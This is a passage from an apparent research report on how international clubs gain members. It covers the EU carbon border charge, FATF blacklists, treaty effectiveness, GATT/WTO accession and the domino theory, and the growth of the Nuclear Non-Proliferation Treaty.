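The EU hesitated for years before introducing a carbon charge on imports. According to Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, one reason was that it had earlier tried to apply its carbon price to international aviation and retreated after a diplomatic row. The stated purpose of the new charge is to stop carbon leakage, the movement of factories and emissions to countries with weaker climate policies. Mehling and colleagues found little evidence of significant leakage, but thought the charge was already speeding up carbon pricing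 elsewhere.

Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), by two of the researchers behind the main statistical study, calls the charge a "unilateral version" of a climate club. The comparison is useful but loose, because nobody joins, outsiders get no vote on the rules, and the penalty is much narrower than the uniform tariff Nordhaus proposed. Both Bourany's model and Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's suggest that a charge of this type would achieve little.

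### Measured and modelled effects on other countries

Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy (2026), in *Carbon pricing beyond borders*, tested whether governments responded anyway. Using data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025, they examined whether countries whose trade was more exposed to the charge became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the European Commission previewed the plan in 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting a carbon pricing policy by about 2 percent. The effect was concentrated in high- and upper-middle-income countries, and poorer countries barely responded.

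The timing and the link with exposure make it hard to dismiss this as a worldwide trend, since a general rise in climate concern would not mainly affect countries that sell steel or fertiliser to Europe. But exposed countries differ in other ways. Some are neighbours that want closer ties with the EU, or even membership, which gives them other reasons to copy its laws. The study also counts policies regardless of their strength, so a country with a very low carbon price is an adopter. And the data end before importers owed anything.

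Government statements support the statistical result. *Safeguarding the EU's CBAM to strengthen global partnerships* (Pander Maat, Belton and Leturcq, 2026) reports that officials in Indonesia and Morocco openly credited the charge with prompting their carbon pricing laws. Turkey set up an emissions trading scheme in 2025 and obtained partial recognition of it for its steel exports. India started a scheme the same year, but its carbon price is so far below the EU's that deducting it from the charge makes almost no difference.

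Brazil is a less convincing example, although supporters of the charge often cite it. It adopted emissions trading in December 2024, but DevelopmentAid's *Global reactions to the EU’s carbon border adjustment* puts its exports to the EU that face the charge at only 0.1 percent of national output. With so little at stake, the government probably had other reasons for adopting it.

Timothé Beaufils, Joschka Wanner and Leonie Wenz modelled which countries would gain by adopting a carbon price. The model covers 43 countries and 56 economic sectors and sets the EU's price at $100 a ton, according to *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), published by PIK, the Potsdam institute that led the work. In the model, the EU's policy cuts world emissions by 305 million tonnes a year without a border charge. Adding the charge raises the cut to 399 million by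 reducing leakage. If other countries can respond with their own carbon prices, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do so, and the cut reaches 691 million.

That last step comes from a simulation, and the countries in it differ from those that the reports from Indonesia, Morocco and Turkey would suggest. One likely reason is that real governments can adopt a token carbon price, while countries in the model must decide whether a serious one is worth paying. In the model, China joins the coalition only if the price is below $20 a ton. Extending the charge to more sectors could make joining worthwhile for the United States.

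### Resistance to the carbon charge

High exposure can also turn a government against the charge. An index by Indra Overland and Rahat Sabyrbekov, cited by Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), suggests that opposition is strongest in countries that sell a large share of the covered goods to the EU, produce them with high emissions and have little capacity to develop cleaner methods. Exposed countries that can adapt tend to introduce a carbon price, while those that cannot are more likely to object. These two groups correspond roughly to free-riders and states that lack the means to comply.

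Russia filed a complaint about the EU's carbon border charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India and South Africa have threatened to do the same. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have repeatedly raised the issue at UN climate talks. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Carbon markets as a response to the EU CBAM* quotes the 2025 Rio de Janeiro Declaration, in which the BRICS countries called the charge "unilateral and discriminatory". Several of these critics have introduced carbon prices at home, so a government's public opposition is a poor guide to what it will do.

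Others have asked for exceptions. The EU promised the United States in August 2025 that it would work on "additional flexibilities", though Pander Maat and colleagues expect any changes to apply to every country. India asked for an exemption for small companies during trade negotiations but did not get one. In January 2026 it did get a guarantee that no other country would be treated better, along with technical cooperation and support for its industry.

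It is simpler for companies to sell elsewhere. Aytun, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Even the Announcement Matters*, found that exporters responded to the expected cost mainly by switching markets and invested little in cleaner production. Mozambique, which sends three quarters of its affected exports to the EU, is considering buyers in South Asia and the Middle East. Exporters should have fewer alternative markets as more countries adopt similar charges. Britain and Australia are expected to do so, but China, the largest alternative market for many of these goods, is among the critics.

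Rich countries paid developing countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol, whereas revenue from the carbon charge goes to the EU. A proposal from December 2025 would spend some of that revenue to help European exporters. Pander Maat and colleagues warn that this would undermine the claim that the charge exists to protect the climate, and want at least a quarter of the revenue to support the least developed countries instead.

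MIT CEEPR (2026) suggests several ways for exporting countries to keep the revenue from the charge, such as having exporters buy extra allowances at home or combining a high official price with free allowances for industry. These would make the charge easier to accept but might make it less effective, because a government could collect the money on exports to Europe while leaving most of its economy unaffected.

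### Blacklists that banks enforce

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty or customs officers, and its recommendations are not legally binding. It has about forty members but expects nearly every country to follow the recommendations. FATF and its regional partners review each country in turn. Countries with serious gaps that have agreed to fix them go on the grey list, and the worst cases go on a blacklist.

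Banks make it expensive for a country to be on these lists. A bank in New York that handles dollar payments for a bank in a listed country could face a large fine if criminal money passes through, so it may ask for more documents, charge more or close the account. Importers in the listed country then wait longer to pay their suppliers, and borrowing abroad may become more expensive. FATF asks governments to require extra checks for blacklisted countries, but banks often act without such an order to protect themselves. Members can therefore keep up the pressure more easily than with a tariff, which some of their own industries would lobby to remove. This helps explain why the proposed International AI Organization borrows from FATF as well as from aviation safety certification.

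The number of countries with adequate laws against terrorist financing rose sharply after the Financial Action Task Force began its current system of public lists in 2010. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse finds that being listed made a country more likely to pass such laws. She attributes this to banks and investors, who treat a listing as credible information about risk. The pressure should be greatest on countries that compete for foreign capital.

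This is good evidence of legal change, but passing a law is among the easiest ways for a government to get off a list. It is harder for an outside reviewer to judge whether police and prosecutors use the law than whether it exists. FATF recognised the problem in 2013, when it began to grade how well a country's system works separately from what its laws say. Governments with little foreign banking to lose can also hold out for a long time. Iran and North Korea have each spent more than a decade on the blacklist.

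### Which treaties produce their intended effects

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first statistical review of treaties across many fields, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

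Poirier reports in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. Barrett's work suggests this is because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a state that breaks its promise can lose access to the market of the state it has harmed. But countries cannot withhold a stable ozone layer or climate from one state alone.

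The evidence behind the comparison is thin. The researchers found 224 studies, but only about 82 reported results in enough detail for the main analysis, and those covered 53 treaties out of more than 250,000. A finding of "no measurable effect" often means that few people have looked carefully. Von Stein's concern about the IMF also applies here, since governments may sign trade treaties when they already plan to open their markets.

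The review also found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. This is only limited support for starting with a small coalition, because small forums negotiate different subjects from large ones and their members may agree more to begin with. The enforcement the review measured is also mostly punishment of members that break the rules, whereas Montreal's trade ban punished states for staying outside the treaty. A treaty can be good at one kind of enforcement and poor at the other.

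## How trade agreements drew in new members

The trading system, which Nordhaus used as an example of a successful club, grew slowly. In 1960, more than a decade after the GATT's founding, fewer than half of the world's countries belonged to it. By 2015, the WTO's members accounted for 98 percent of world trade (Davis and Wilf, *Joining the Club*, 2017). More than 60 countries had used a rule that let former colonies of members join without negotiating. Most of the others had to bargain for entry, on terms that varied widely.

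### What an outsider lacked

Under the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that cuts its tariff on Japanese cars to 5 percent must also charge 5 percent on cars from every other member. Small members could therefore benefit from bargains between large ones without offering much in return.

Outsiders had no right to the lower rates. Members often granted them through separate treaties, but could also withdraw them. The United States gave China its normal tariff rates from 1980, for example, but the president had to renew them every year, and after 1989 members of Congress repeatedly tried to end them. WTO membership gave China a legal right to those rates.

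The value of membership is hard to measure. Rose (2002), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, used more than 50 years of data on 175 countries and found little evidence that members traded differently from outsiders. Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied in 2007 that many countries took part in the system without formally belonging to it. When they counted those countries as participants, they found that the system did increase trade. If they are right, Rose's outsiders were already receiving many of the benefits, which would help explain why some governments were in no hurry to join.

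### Lighter terms for early members

The GATT set no economic test for new members. An applicant negotiates with a working party, which any existing member can join, and the full membership then decides, usually by consensus. Russia's working party had as many as 50 members, each of which could ask for concessions.

Early applicants often gave up very little. South Korea joined in 1967 after three meetings of its working party and assurances that it would not have to open its markets much. Poland joined the same year and kept its centrally planned economy. It promised to increase its imports from members every year instead of making the usual tariff commitments. India, a member since 1948, still has the right to charge tariffs averaging close to 50 percent.

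China applied in 1986. Talks about moderate reforms advanced quickly until 1989, when members suspended the talks over the Tiananmen Square massacre. When they resumed in 1992, members demanded much larger changes, and after 1995 applicants also had to accept the WTO's broader rules. China joined in December 2001 with tariff ceilings averaging about 10 percent. It also accepted conditions that existing members did not face, including a 12-year period in which other members could restrict surges in imports from China more easily than surges from elsewhere.

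China's trade was equal to 25 percent of its national output when it applied for membership and 43 percent when it joined the World Trade Organization 15 years later. Members had demanded many of its reforms as a condition of entry, which is better evidence of a club's influence than the reforms countries made before signing the IMF's Article VIII. But China had begun opening its economy in 1978, and some of its leaders wanted outside commitments to help overcome opposition at home. Accession probably made the reforms faster and harder to reverse but was not their original cause. China was also an unusual holdout because, for most of those 15 years, it wanted to join and the members kept it waiting.

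Strict terms can benefit the country that accepts them. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, found that accession tended to raise income only in countries that went through rigorous procedures. Countries that complete such procedures may already be the most determined reformers, although Tang and Wei tried to correct for this.

### Political friends joined sooner

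Davis and Wilf tested whether trade or politics better explained which countries joined the GATT or WTO. They recorded when 144 countries became eligible to join between 1948 and 2014 and how long each took to apply. They measured a country's political closeness to the members by its level of democracy, its alliances with them and how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations.

Countries that were politically closer to existing members applied sooner. A country with a voting record like Bolivia's during the Cold War was 23 percentage points more likely to apply in its first year of eligibility than one with a record like Bulgaria's in the 1980s. Openness to trade predicted earlier application only in analyses that left out some of the political measures. How much a country already traded with members made no consistent difference.

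The share of the world's countries that already belonged had no significant effect either. This is evidence against the idea that each accession makes the next country more likely to join, but the test is weak because the share rose steadily over time and its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes.

Members helped their allies join and obstructed their rivals. The United States supported Japan's entry in 1955 by offering other members better access to the American market if they lowered their tariffs on Japanese goods. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States blocked its negotiations until 2005, when Western governments offered to let them begin as an incentive in talks about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's working party then had no chairperson for years because members would not agree to appoint one.

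Such favours are only part of the explanation. Former colonies could join without members' approval, yet those politically closest to members still applied sooner. Davis and Wilf acknowledge that their data cannot prove causation. A government's belief in open markets might lead it both to vote with the United States and to seek to join a trade club.

Davis extended the argument to more than 200 economic organisations in the 2023 book *Discriminatory Clubs*, and found that political alignment and trade ties both made membership more likely. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025), a later summary, warns that organisations can become less effective when members admit too many states for strategic reasons, because expulsion is rare. Carnegie's *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* discusses leading states' dilemma over whether to keep rivals out for security reasons or let them in.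 A club that always excludes rivals for security reasons will grow quickly among friendly states but may never include the states whose behaviour it most needs to change.

### The domino theory

The economist Richard Baldwin proposed a domino theory of trade agreements in 1993. When two countries remove tariffs on each other's goods, exporters in a third country still face them. Buyers switch to suppliers inside the agreement, which economists call trade diversion. The third country's exporters then press their government to join or to sign a similar agreement. If it does, exporters in the countries still outside face more competitors with tariff-free access, and they press their own governments harder.

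Baldwin developed the theory to explain events in Europe. Six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957. Britain and six others formed a rival free trade association in 1960, but Britain applied to join the Community the following year and entered in 1973 with Denmark and Ireland. In 1986, the Community's members agreed to build a single market by removing many of the remaining barriers among themselves. Austria applied to join in 1989, Sweden in 1991, and Finland, Switzerland and Norway in 1992.

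The end of the Cold War could also explain the wave of applications, because it made membership easier for neutral countries. But Austria applied months before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain all of them. The economist André Sapir found in 1997 that estimates of trade diversion rose sharply just before the Community expanded, which fits the theory.

Exporters did not always get their way. Austria, Sweden and Finland joined the EU in 1995, but Norwegian voters rejected membership, and Switzerland suspended its application after its voters rejected a looser agreement. Norway chose to participate in the single market without joining the EU, so it follows most of the market's rules but has no vote on them.

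In *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010) adapted the theory to agreements between pairs of countries. The table applies their model to three equal countries, A, B and C, with trade barriers halfway between no trade and free trade on the model's scale. It shows the immediate effect on the profits of A's manufacturers, with normal profits set at 100.

| Free trade agreements in force | Profits of A's firms |
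|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| A and B | 105 |
| B and C | 90 |
| B and C, A and B | 93 |
| All three pairs | 100 |

At first, A's firms have little reason to lobby for an agreement with B. It would raise their profits to 105, but new firms would enter the market and compete the gain away. If B and C sign an agreement, the profits of A's firms fall to 90. These firms have already paid for their factories and cannot quickly leave the business, so they now have reason to lobby for an agreement that would raise their profits to 93. A's government may therefore sign an agreement that it previously rejected, even though nothing has changed within A.

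To test this, Baldwin and Jaimovich built an index of the pressure on each country to sign an agreement with a given partner. Suppose a country sells 40 percent of its exports to Japan, and Japan buys 25 percent of its imports from Australia. An agreement between Japan and Australia would add 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, to the pressure on that country to sign with Japan. The country stands to lose more if it depends more on the Japanese market, or if Australia, its newly favoured rival, supplies more of Japan's imports.

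The researchers applied the index to 113 countries from 1977 to 2005. In a typical year, about 0.7 percent of country pairs without an agreement signed one. An increase of one standard deviation in the index raised the odds of signing by 43 percent, to a probability of about 1 percent. When the researchers replaced the real trade shares with random numbers, the effect disappeared, so the result does not simply reflect the general spread of trade agreements.

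The domino effect is real but modest. Adding the index improved the model's fit only slightly, and the distance between two countries and the size of their economies had larger effects. Countries with very different political systems were also much less likely to sign with each other. The agreements that spread were mostly separate ones with different terms, whereas a club with common rules needs outsiders to sign the same agreement.

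### Joining and still losing

Country A's firms had profits of 100 before B and C made their agreement, which cut those profits to 90. A then signs with B to raise them to 93. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued more generally in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a group of states that can go ahead alone can take away the situation that others preferred. The others may then join because staying out has become worse, and still be worse off than if the group had never formed.

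Mexico was one of Gruber's main examples. It had broken off nearly completed GATT talks in 1979 to show its independence from the United States, and joined only in 1986. Two years later, Canada and the United States signed a free trade agreement that gave Canadian exporters an advantage over Mexican ones in the United States, Mexico's largest market. In Gruber's account, Mexico later decided to negotiate what became the North American Free Trade Agreement partly because of that disadvantage.

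It is harder to tell whether an outsider loses overall, because the profits in the table leave out consumers, who gain from cheaper imports. The profits of A's firms also return to 100 if all three countries sign with one another, so the loss may be temporary if the club keeps growing and permanent if it stops. Rising membership alone does not show that a club has benefited the states that joined, or that they would stay if an alternative became available.

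### Whether regional deals help or hinder wider ones

The GATT allows exceptions to most-favoured-nation treatment for free trade areas and customs unions that cover substantially all trade between their members. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati has long argued that these deals undermine the wider trading system. Baldwin (2006), in *Multilateralising Regionalism*, argues that even overlapping deals can become the basis for global free trade.

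Whether a trade bloc expands depends greatly on who controls entry. Baldwin and Jaimovich cite a 1996 model by Sang-Seung Yi in which worldwide free trade is stable if any country can join a bloc, but not necessarily if existing members can refuse newcomers. Members may want to keep newcomers out because they profit from their advantage over outsiders. The order of negotiation also matters. Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2004), in *Negotiating Free Trade*, modelled a leading country that can bargain with others one at a time or all together, and found that its choice depends on how each agreement affects the countries left out.

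The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) gives its members this power to refuse. Eleven countries signed it in 2018, after the United States had withdrawn from an earlier version. Applicants must show that they can meet its rules and have kept their existing trade commitments, and every member must agree to admit them. Britain became the first new member in December 2024, although its government expected membership to add less than 0.1 percent to national output. Its political reasons for joining were probably at least as important as trade.

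China applied to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, in September 2021, and Taiwan applied six days later. By the end of 2025, members had opened negotiations with Costa Rica and Uruguay, which applied later, but not with China or Taiwan. China's subsidies to state-owned companies and its controls on data are obstacles to meeting the agreement's rules. Taiwan's economy is much closer to what the agreement requires, so its long wait is stronger evidence that politics decides who gets in. Admitting Taiwan would anger China, a major trading partner of most members.

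Seven of the CPTPP's members also belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a less demanding agreement that includes China, so exclusion has not divided the region into two separate trade blocs. A country can offer lower tariffs to two groups at once, but belonging to two clubs would be much harder if each required members to deny a technology to the other.

### Agreements among some WTO members

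Some WTO members have made deals that also benefit countries that do not sign. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, participants removed tariffs on products such as computers and semiconductors imported from any WTO member. The agreement would take effect only if participants represented about 90 percent of world trade in those products. The first 29 signers fell short, but enough others joined within months, and the cuts began in July 1997. More than 80 WTO members now take part.

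Negotiators call this a critical-mass agreement, which here means that its signers account for enough trade to tolerate free-riding by the rest. Outsiders face no penalty, so the agreement itself gives them little reason to join. Some, including China, joined because existing members asked them to during WTO accession talks. India joined in 1997 but refused to take part when others extended the agreement to 201 more products in 2015. Its government blamed the original agreement for nearly destroying India's computer hardware industry.

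Newer plurilateral deals, meaning agreements among only some WTO members, have met resistance from countries that do not want to sign them. More than 120 members support an agreement to make foreign investment easier, mainly by simplifying permits and publishing rules. But adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, and India led the opposition that blocked it at the 2024 ministerial conference. India argues that such deals undermine decision-making by the whole membership. The agreement was still outside the rulebook at the start of 2026.

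Groups can avoid this veto by changing only their own commitments. About 70 members did so with rules on licensing foreign service companies, which began to take effect in 2024. The European Union, China and others created a substitute appeals system in 2020, after the United States disabled the WTO's own by blocking the appointment of judges. The substitute applies only to disputes between participants, so it did not need American consent. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025.

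### Small and strict or broad and weak

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that organisations that start small tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start large. Suppose 11 countries want to limit pollution, and the members of an agreement vote on one limit for everybody. If all 11 join, the limit will be the one the sixth-strictest country prefers, but if only the five strictest join, it will be the one the third-strictest prefers. Founders should therefore begin with the committed countries and admit others as they become willing to accept the stricter rule.

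Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on every member having the same limit. The assumption even allows the two strictest countries to pollute more than they would have without an agreement. Many real agreements set different obligations for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gases. A reluctant country can then make a small cut without weakening anyone else's, so excluding it only loses that cut. The GATT's founders invited countries widely and accepted some very protectionist ones.

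Gilligan's argument is convincing for tariffs and emissions, which can differ from country to country, but it does not apply where members need a single rule, such as the interest rate for a shared currency.

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether deeper treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 global environmental treaties and examining several parts of depth separately. They found that more specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Help with compliance increased participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to increase it. They concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members.

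This result is encouraging for strict clubs, but negotiators may include enforcement only when they already know that most countries will accept it, which would make enforcement look like less of a deterrent to joining than it is. The data also come from environmental treaties, whose enforcement is often mild, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would accept intrusive inspections of something it considers vital to its security.

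The effect of admitting more members also changes as an agreement ages. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 conference paper on the GATT and WTO, notes that the few earlier tests comparing agreements found little support for a trade-off. But such tests can miss what happens when members later want deeper commitments. Admitting India in 1948 did not stop other countries from cutting their tariffs, as Gilligan's model would predict. But it gave India a say in every later decision that required consensus, including whether to add the investment agreement to the WTO's rules.

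## How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became nearly universal

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has about 190 members, more than the WTO. A state can join without anyone's permission by depositing a document in London, Moscow or Washington. Those capitals reflect the treaty's unusual origin in the middle of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together and then pressed their own allies to sign.

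### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and every other member promises never to make or acquire them. Because the date is fixed, no other state can join the five.

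The other members also accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections and accounts for nuclear material to check whether anyone has diverted it to weapons. In return, Article IV gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of civil nuclear equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

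Access to civil nuclear technology was only partly exclusive to members, because they could also sell it to states outside the treaty. Article III required safeguards only on the material involved in the sale. An outsider could therefore buy a foreign reactor, admit inspectors to that reactor and keep them out of its other nuclear facilities. Supplier countries later tightened their export rules, but for about two decades a state that stayed out gave up less than the treaty's bargain suggests.

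Many governments thought the terms were unfair. Argentina's diplomats called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. States without nuclear weapons had one means of pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty initially ran for only 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, the members agreed to make it permanent. In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons got a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

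Members have had little to show for the disarmament pledge. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, one of the goals in the 1995 principles, is still not in force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump had declined a Russian proposal to respect its central limits for another year. Yet only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did not do so over disarmament. The disarmament pledge was evidently not the main reason most members stayed.

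### Why two rivals wrote it together

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet leadership worried mainly about West Germany. The United States was then planning a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several allied countries, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. Soviet leaders saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments settled the dispute between 1964 and 1966. Washington gave up the fleet, and Moscow accepted that American weapons could stay on allied soil under American control. In August 1967, the two governments submitted identical draft treaties.

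The superpowers could have agreed to restrain their allies a decade earlier. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that each had seen advantages in letting some of its clients get the bomb, and neither could safely restrain its own side while the other armed its friends. In their account, this changed after France and China became more difficult allies once they had nuclear weapons, and both superpowers decided they didn't want any more nuclear-armed allies. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private and at other states' expense.

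The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of expert reviews. Nuti thinks the decisive change was that Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made both sides want a stable Europe. He also thinks Moscow cared far more about Germany than about China. One document supports this view of Soviet motives particularly well, because in it a Soviet diplomat at the UN explained that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

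On either account, each superpower would restrain its own camp if the other did the same. Global Security Review quotes an American offer to "take responsibility" for the powers associated with the United States if the Soviet Union would do so for its own. A coalition of friends can discipline its members but has no equivalent to offer, so a state that refuses its terms can turn to the opposing camp for protection and technology. After 1968, a West German government that wanted a bomb would have faced opposition from the United States as well as the Soviet Union. The superpowers needed one common interest and enough influence over their own allies for this, but not shared values or much trust. In the trading system, by contrast, Davis and Wilf found that political friends of the existing members applied first.

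The superpowers still could not dictate the whole text. *Into the bargain*, a doctoral thesis by the historian Jonathan Hunt, finds that their cooperation was necessary but not sufficient. The treaty needed broad international consent to be legitimate, and Latin American countries were negotiating their own nuclear-free zone at the same time. Both gave states without nuclear weapons a chance to write their preferences into the treaty.

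### The first signatures

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty's text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. FAS's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reports that 62 countries signed on the day the treaty opened for signature. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* puts membership at 46 when the treaty entered into force in March 1970 and 91 by May 1975. Another 30 states joined in the 1980s.

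Many of these accessions are weak evidence of the treaty's pull. Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Bhutan and Brunei all joined in 1985, according to the Acronym Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2009), and none of them was about to build a bomb. A better test is the eight countries that the American defence department listed in early 1963 as likely to be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years. Of these, Canada, Sweden, Italy, West Germany and Japan had all joined without weapons by 1976. China tested a bomb in 1964 and joined only in 1992, as one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. India and Israel stayed out and built weapons.

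West Germany, Italy and Japan were American allies with American troops on their soil, so they had less need of their own nuclear deterrent, but they were still slow to join. West Germany signed in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor with a policy of improving relations with the Soviet bloc, and ratified in 1975. Japan waited until 1976 to ratify, after it had secured inspection terms comparable to those of European members. The historian Hal Brands asks in Maddux's forum how much these governments were reassured by the American promise of protection and how much by the soldiers stationed there to back it up.

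Two other American allies needed direct pressure. South Korea ratified in April 1975, when the United States and Canada were linking reactor deals to its membership. Taiwan had ratified in 1970 but ran a covert nuclear weapons programme until American pressure ended it in the 1980s.

### What changed the late joiners' minds

The states that held out longest had different reasons for staying out, and joined after different things had changed.

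| State | Position in 1968 | Joined | Likeliest reason for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Voted for the text | 1991 | End of apartheid and of the war in Angola |
| China | Called it discriminatory | 1992 | Standing after 1989, at little cost |
| France | Abstained | 1992 | End of the Cold War, at little cost |
| Argentina | Abstained | 1995 | Civilian rule and a settlement with Brazil |
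| Brazil | Abstained | 1998 | The same settlement, then Argentina's entry |
| Cuba | Voted against | 2002 | Standing, at almost no cost |

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991, as it admitted two years later. The Arms Control Association notes that observers saw the dismantling as preparation for the end of white rule. The military threat had also receded, because a 1988 agreement provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola. In 1990, the government said it would join if its neighbours did. Zambia and Tanzania, which had both voted against the treaty in 1968, joined a few weeks before South Africa. Sanctions are a less convincing explanation than their timing suggests. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day South Africa joined, but Congress had made that conditional on dismantling apartheid,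 not on nuclear policy. The treaty did not cause South Africa to disarm, but it provided inspectors who could confirm that it had.

China and France joined as nuclear-weapon states and so gave up no weapons. France had announced in 1968 that it would behave as though it were a member. The main new legal limits on both countries were on what they could export and whom they could help. France declared its intention to join in June 1991, and China followed in August, when it was trying to recover from its isolation after the Tiananmen Square massacre. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War had also made it more awkward for a major nuclear exporter to stay outside the treaty. Concern for reputation is a plausible explanation for their decisions, mainly because joining required them to change so little.

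Argentina and Brazil are the clearest case of two rivals changing course together. Both had military governments that rejected the treaty and secretly worked on enriching uranium. After civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, both countries declared their nuclear programmes peaceful, and their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991, the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes and agreed to admit the IAEA as well. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* dates Brazil's accession to 18 September 1998.

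Argentina and Brazil had accepted full inspections years before they joined the treaty, much as many countries had removed their payment restrictions before signing the IMF's Article VIII. American pressure and restrictions on technology may have helped, and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, wanted close relations with Washington. But each country worried mainly about the other, and their own agreement dealt with that. Argentina's and Chile's accessions in 1995 left Brazil as the only large Latin American country outside the treaty. Brazil's later accession fits the idea of critical mass, although by then it had little left to give up.

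Cuba abandoned its unfinished nuclear reactors in 2000. In September 2002 it announced at the UN that it would join the treaty, presenting the decision as support for multilateral diplomacy. Four months earlier, a senior American official had accused it of researching biological weapons, which gave it a reason to want a better record on arms control. It received no apparent material reward, and the American trade embargo stayed in place. Of the six, Cuba is probably the best example of a state that joined to improve its reputation.

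Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up more than most latecomers to the treaty. All three had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when they became independent, and in 1992 they committed to joining as non-nuclear states. Ukraine joined last, in December 1994. In exchange, it received money, reactor fuel, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022, so a government considering a similar exchange today would have good reason to ask for stronger guarantees.

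### Bargain or cartel

Historians and political scientists have long explained the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on other states. Coe and Vaynman argue that each explanation depends on the other. The superpowers could not have coerced dozens of determined states, but they only had to coerce a few because most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. Those governments could safely comply because they expected the superpowers to stop their rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman found support for this argument in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

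Verdier's formal model in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* divides states in a similar way. States that lose little by complying join on the treaty's standard terms, and those that lose somewhat more get individual deals with a superpower. Those that would lose the most stay out and face punishment. This combination of a common treaty and private side payments is close to what Dutta and Mateen found necessary for a large club in their climate model.

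Other researchers put more weight on the United States alone. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, Gavin (2015) argues that Washington has tried since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies. Its methods ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin, 2019) adds that newer historical work has done much to undermine the grand bargain as an explanation. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries the United States coerced or persuaded to abandon their programmes.

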